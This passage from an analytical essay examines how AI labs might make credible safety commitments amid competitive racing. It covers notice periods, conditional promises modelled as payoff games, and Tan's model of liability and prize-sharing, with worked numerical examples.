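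The filing for Anthropic's share listing provides a weaker check. On 26 October the company told investors it had chosen to delay the training by more than a month. A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches believed some delay had occurred. But securities law protects investors from being misled about a company's plans. It does not require the company to keep its safety promises, which shareholders might even prefer it to break.

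Requiring board approval can slow a lab's attempt to loosen its commitments, especially if some directors do not answer to shareholders. It does little if the directors share the managers' fear of falling behind. A lab could also require six months' public notice before any change that makes its policy less demanding takes effect. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it. Six months is also long enough for another lab to take the lead, so managers would have less reason to rewrite the policy in response to one rival's release. SB 53 does not provide this protection, because its 30-day period begins after the change.

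A notice period would also delay corrections to a badly designed rule, though the lab could exempt changes that an outside reviewer agreed were no less protective. The larger weakness is that the lab could repeal the notice period, unless a contract required it or an independent body could veto the repeal.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab can promise to hold back for only as long as its rivals do. Such a promise sounds weaker than an absolute one but can be easier to believe. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing.

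If the first lab promises to hold back whatever happens, its rival does best by racing. The first lab then gets nothing and could gain 1 by breaking its word, so the rival has reason to doubt the promise. If the first lab promises to hold back only while the rival does, a rival that races openly soon ends up with 1 instead of 3. The rival therefore does better to hold back, and the first lab never has to keep a promise that would ruin it.

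This works only if each lab can see what the other is doing. Let q be the chance that the first lab detects a rival racing in secret. The rival gains 4 if nobody notices and 1 if the first lab notices and races too, so it gains 4 − 3q on average. It does better by cheating if q is below one third. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, it would do better by cheating if q were below about 78%.

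The arrangement can also collapse when nobody has cheated. A lab that cannot tell whether its rival is complying may resume racing, as Anthropic's existing rule on delays largely permits. The rival then sees this and resumes too. OpenAI acknowledged that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Evaluators working inside several companies could help by confirming that each was keeping to the terms, without revealing its research secrets.

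A promise that depends on rivals' actions gets weaker as it depends on more rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a slowdown that would apply only if every rival joined, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one would always refuse. Scientific American quoted a sceptic who thought Elon Musk would never slow down. A lab could instead make its promise depend only on the few developers close enough to overtake it, and keep its less burdensome safeguards unconditionally.

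Conditional promises may also carry more legal risk than absolute ones. A public offer to slow down if a competitor does the same looks more like an invitation to agree than a decision made alone. A lab could reduce the risk by tying its promise to a government rule or an independent body's published findings.

### Changing what a laggard gains by going first

Liability and prize-sharing would change the rewards instead of relying on promises. David Tan analyses both in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players can deploy AGI, and whoever goes first pays a cost, I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the second player receives a share, S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

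- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe cancels out when a player compares the two, so the player does better by going first if V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π).

Take V = 50, D = 200, I = 10 and an 80% chance that the first player's AGI is safe. The last column shows what changes if that player thinks its rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe:

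| Arrangement | Going first | Letting an equally safe rival go first | Letting a less safe rival go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −10 | −40 | −60 |
| Liability of 200 for whoever goes first, if disaster strikes | −50 | −40 | −60 |
| Second player receives 40% of the value | −26 | −24 | −46 |
| Liability of 100 and a 20% share | −38 | −32 | −53 |

Without intervention, a player deploys even though it expects to lose 10, because it expects to lose 40 if its rival deploys first. Each of the other arrangements makes waiting the better choice if the rival is equally safe. The last one combines two measures that would each be too weak alone.

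None of these incentives works on a player that considers its rival less safe. Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety, or 20 in the example. A safety-focused lab that distrusts the leader may therefore need stronger incentives to wait than an ordinary company would. In the example, liability alone would have to exceed 250.

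Tan also calculates what would make a player wait as long as a planner who counts both players' losses would. Either liability would have to be 2D (400 in the example), or the second player would have to receive about 44% of the value. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral, and considers liability most useful for accidents that society would survive.

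The collateral might not have to be so large. In Tan's formula, the developer pays the liability only if a disaster happens, but the accompanying proposal would confiscate collateral whenever a developer deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a certain loss of 80 has the same effect as a 20% chance of losing 400.

Advance collateral would matter most for a lagging lab with little money. Such a lab has less to lose from ordinary liability than a rich one, because it cannot pay more than it owns. But it would also have more trouble raising collateral, so a safety rule could give the leader another advantage. Amodei wants to preserve existing liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, which is a much weaker incentive than Tan's model requires.

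Tan's two players are equally capable, so the formulas do not describe a race with a leader and a laggard, which Tan discusses only in words. If monitoring shows that nobody is close to AGI, a leader has time to be careful. If it shows that the leader is about to deploy, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, which gives the laggard something to lose by causing a disaster.

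The model also assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys, so it excludes a pause that both keep. The loser gets almost nothing unless the players agree to share. AI companies today can earn large revenues in second or third place, which should already make them less desperate than Tan's players.

No leading lab is known to have promised its competitors a share of such a prize. Zvi noted that Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, but this gives a rival no reason to wait. Labs that agreed to split future profits would also have less reason to compete, so they would probably need a government's approval before signing.
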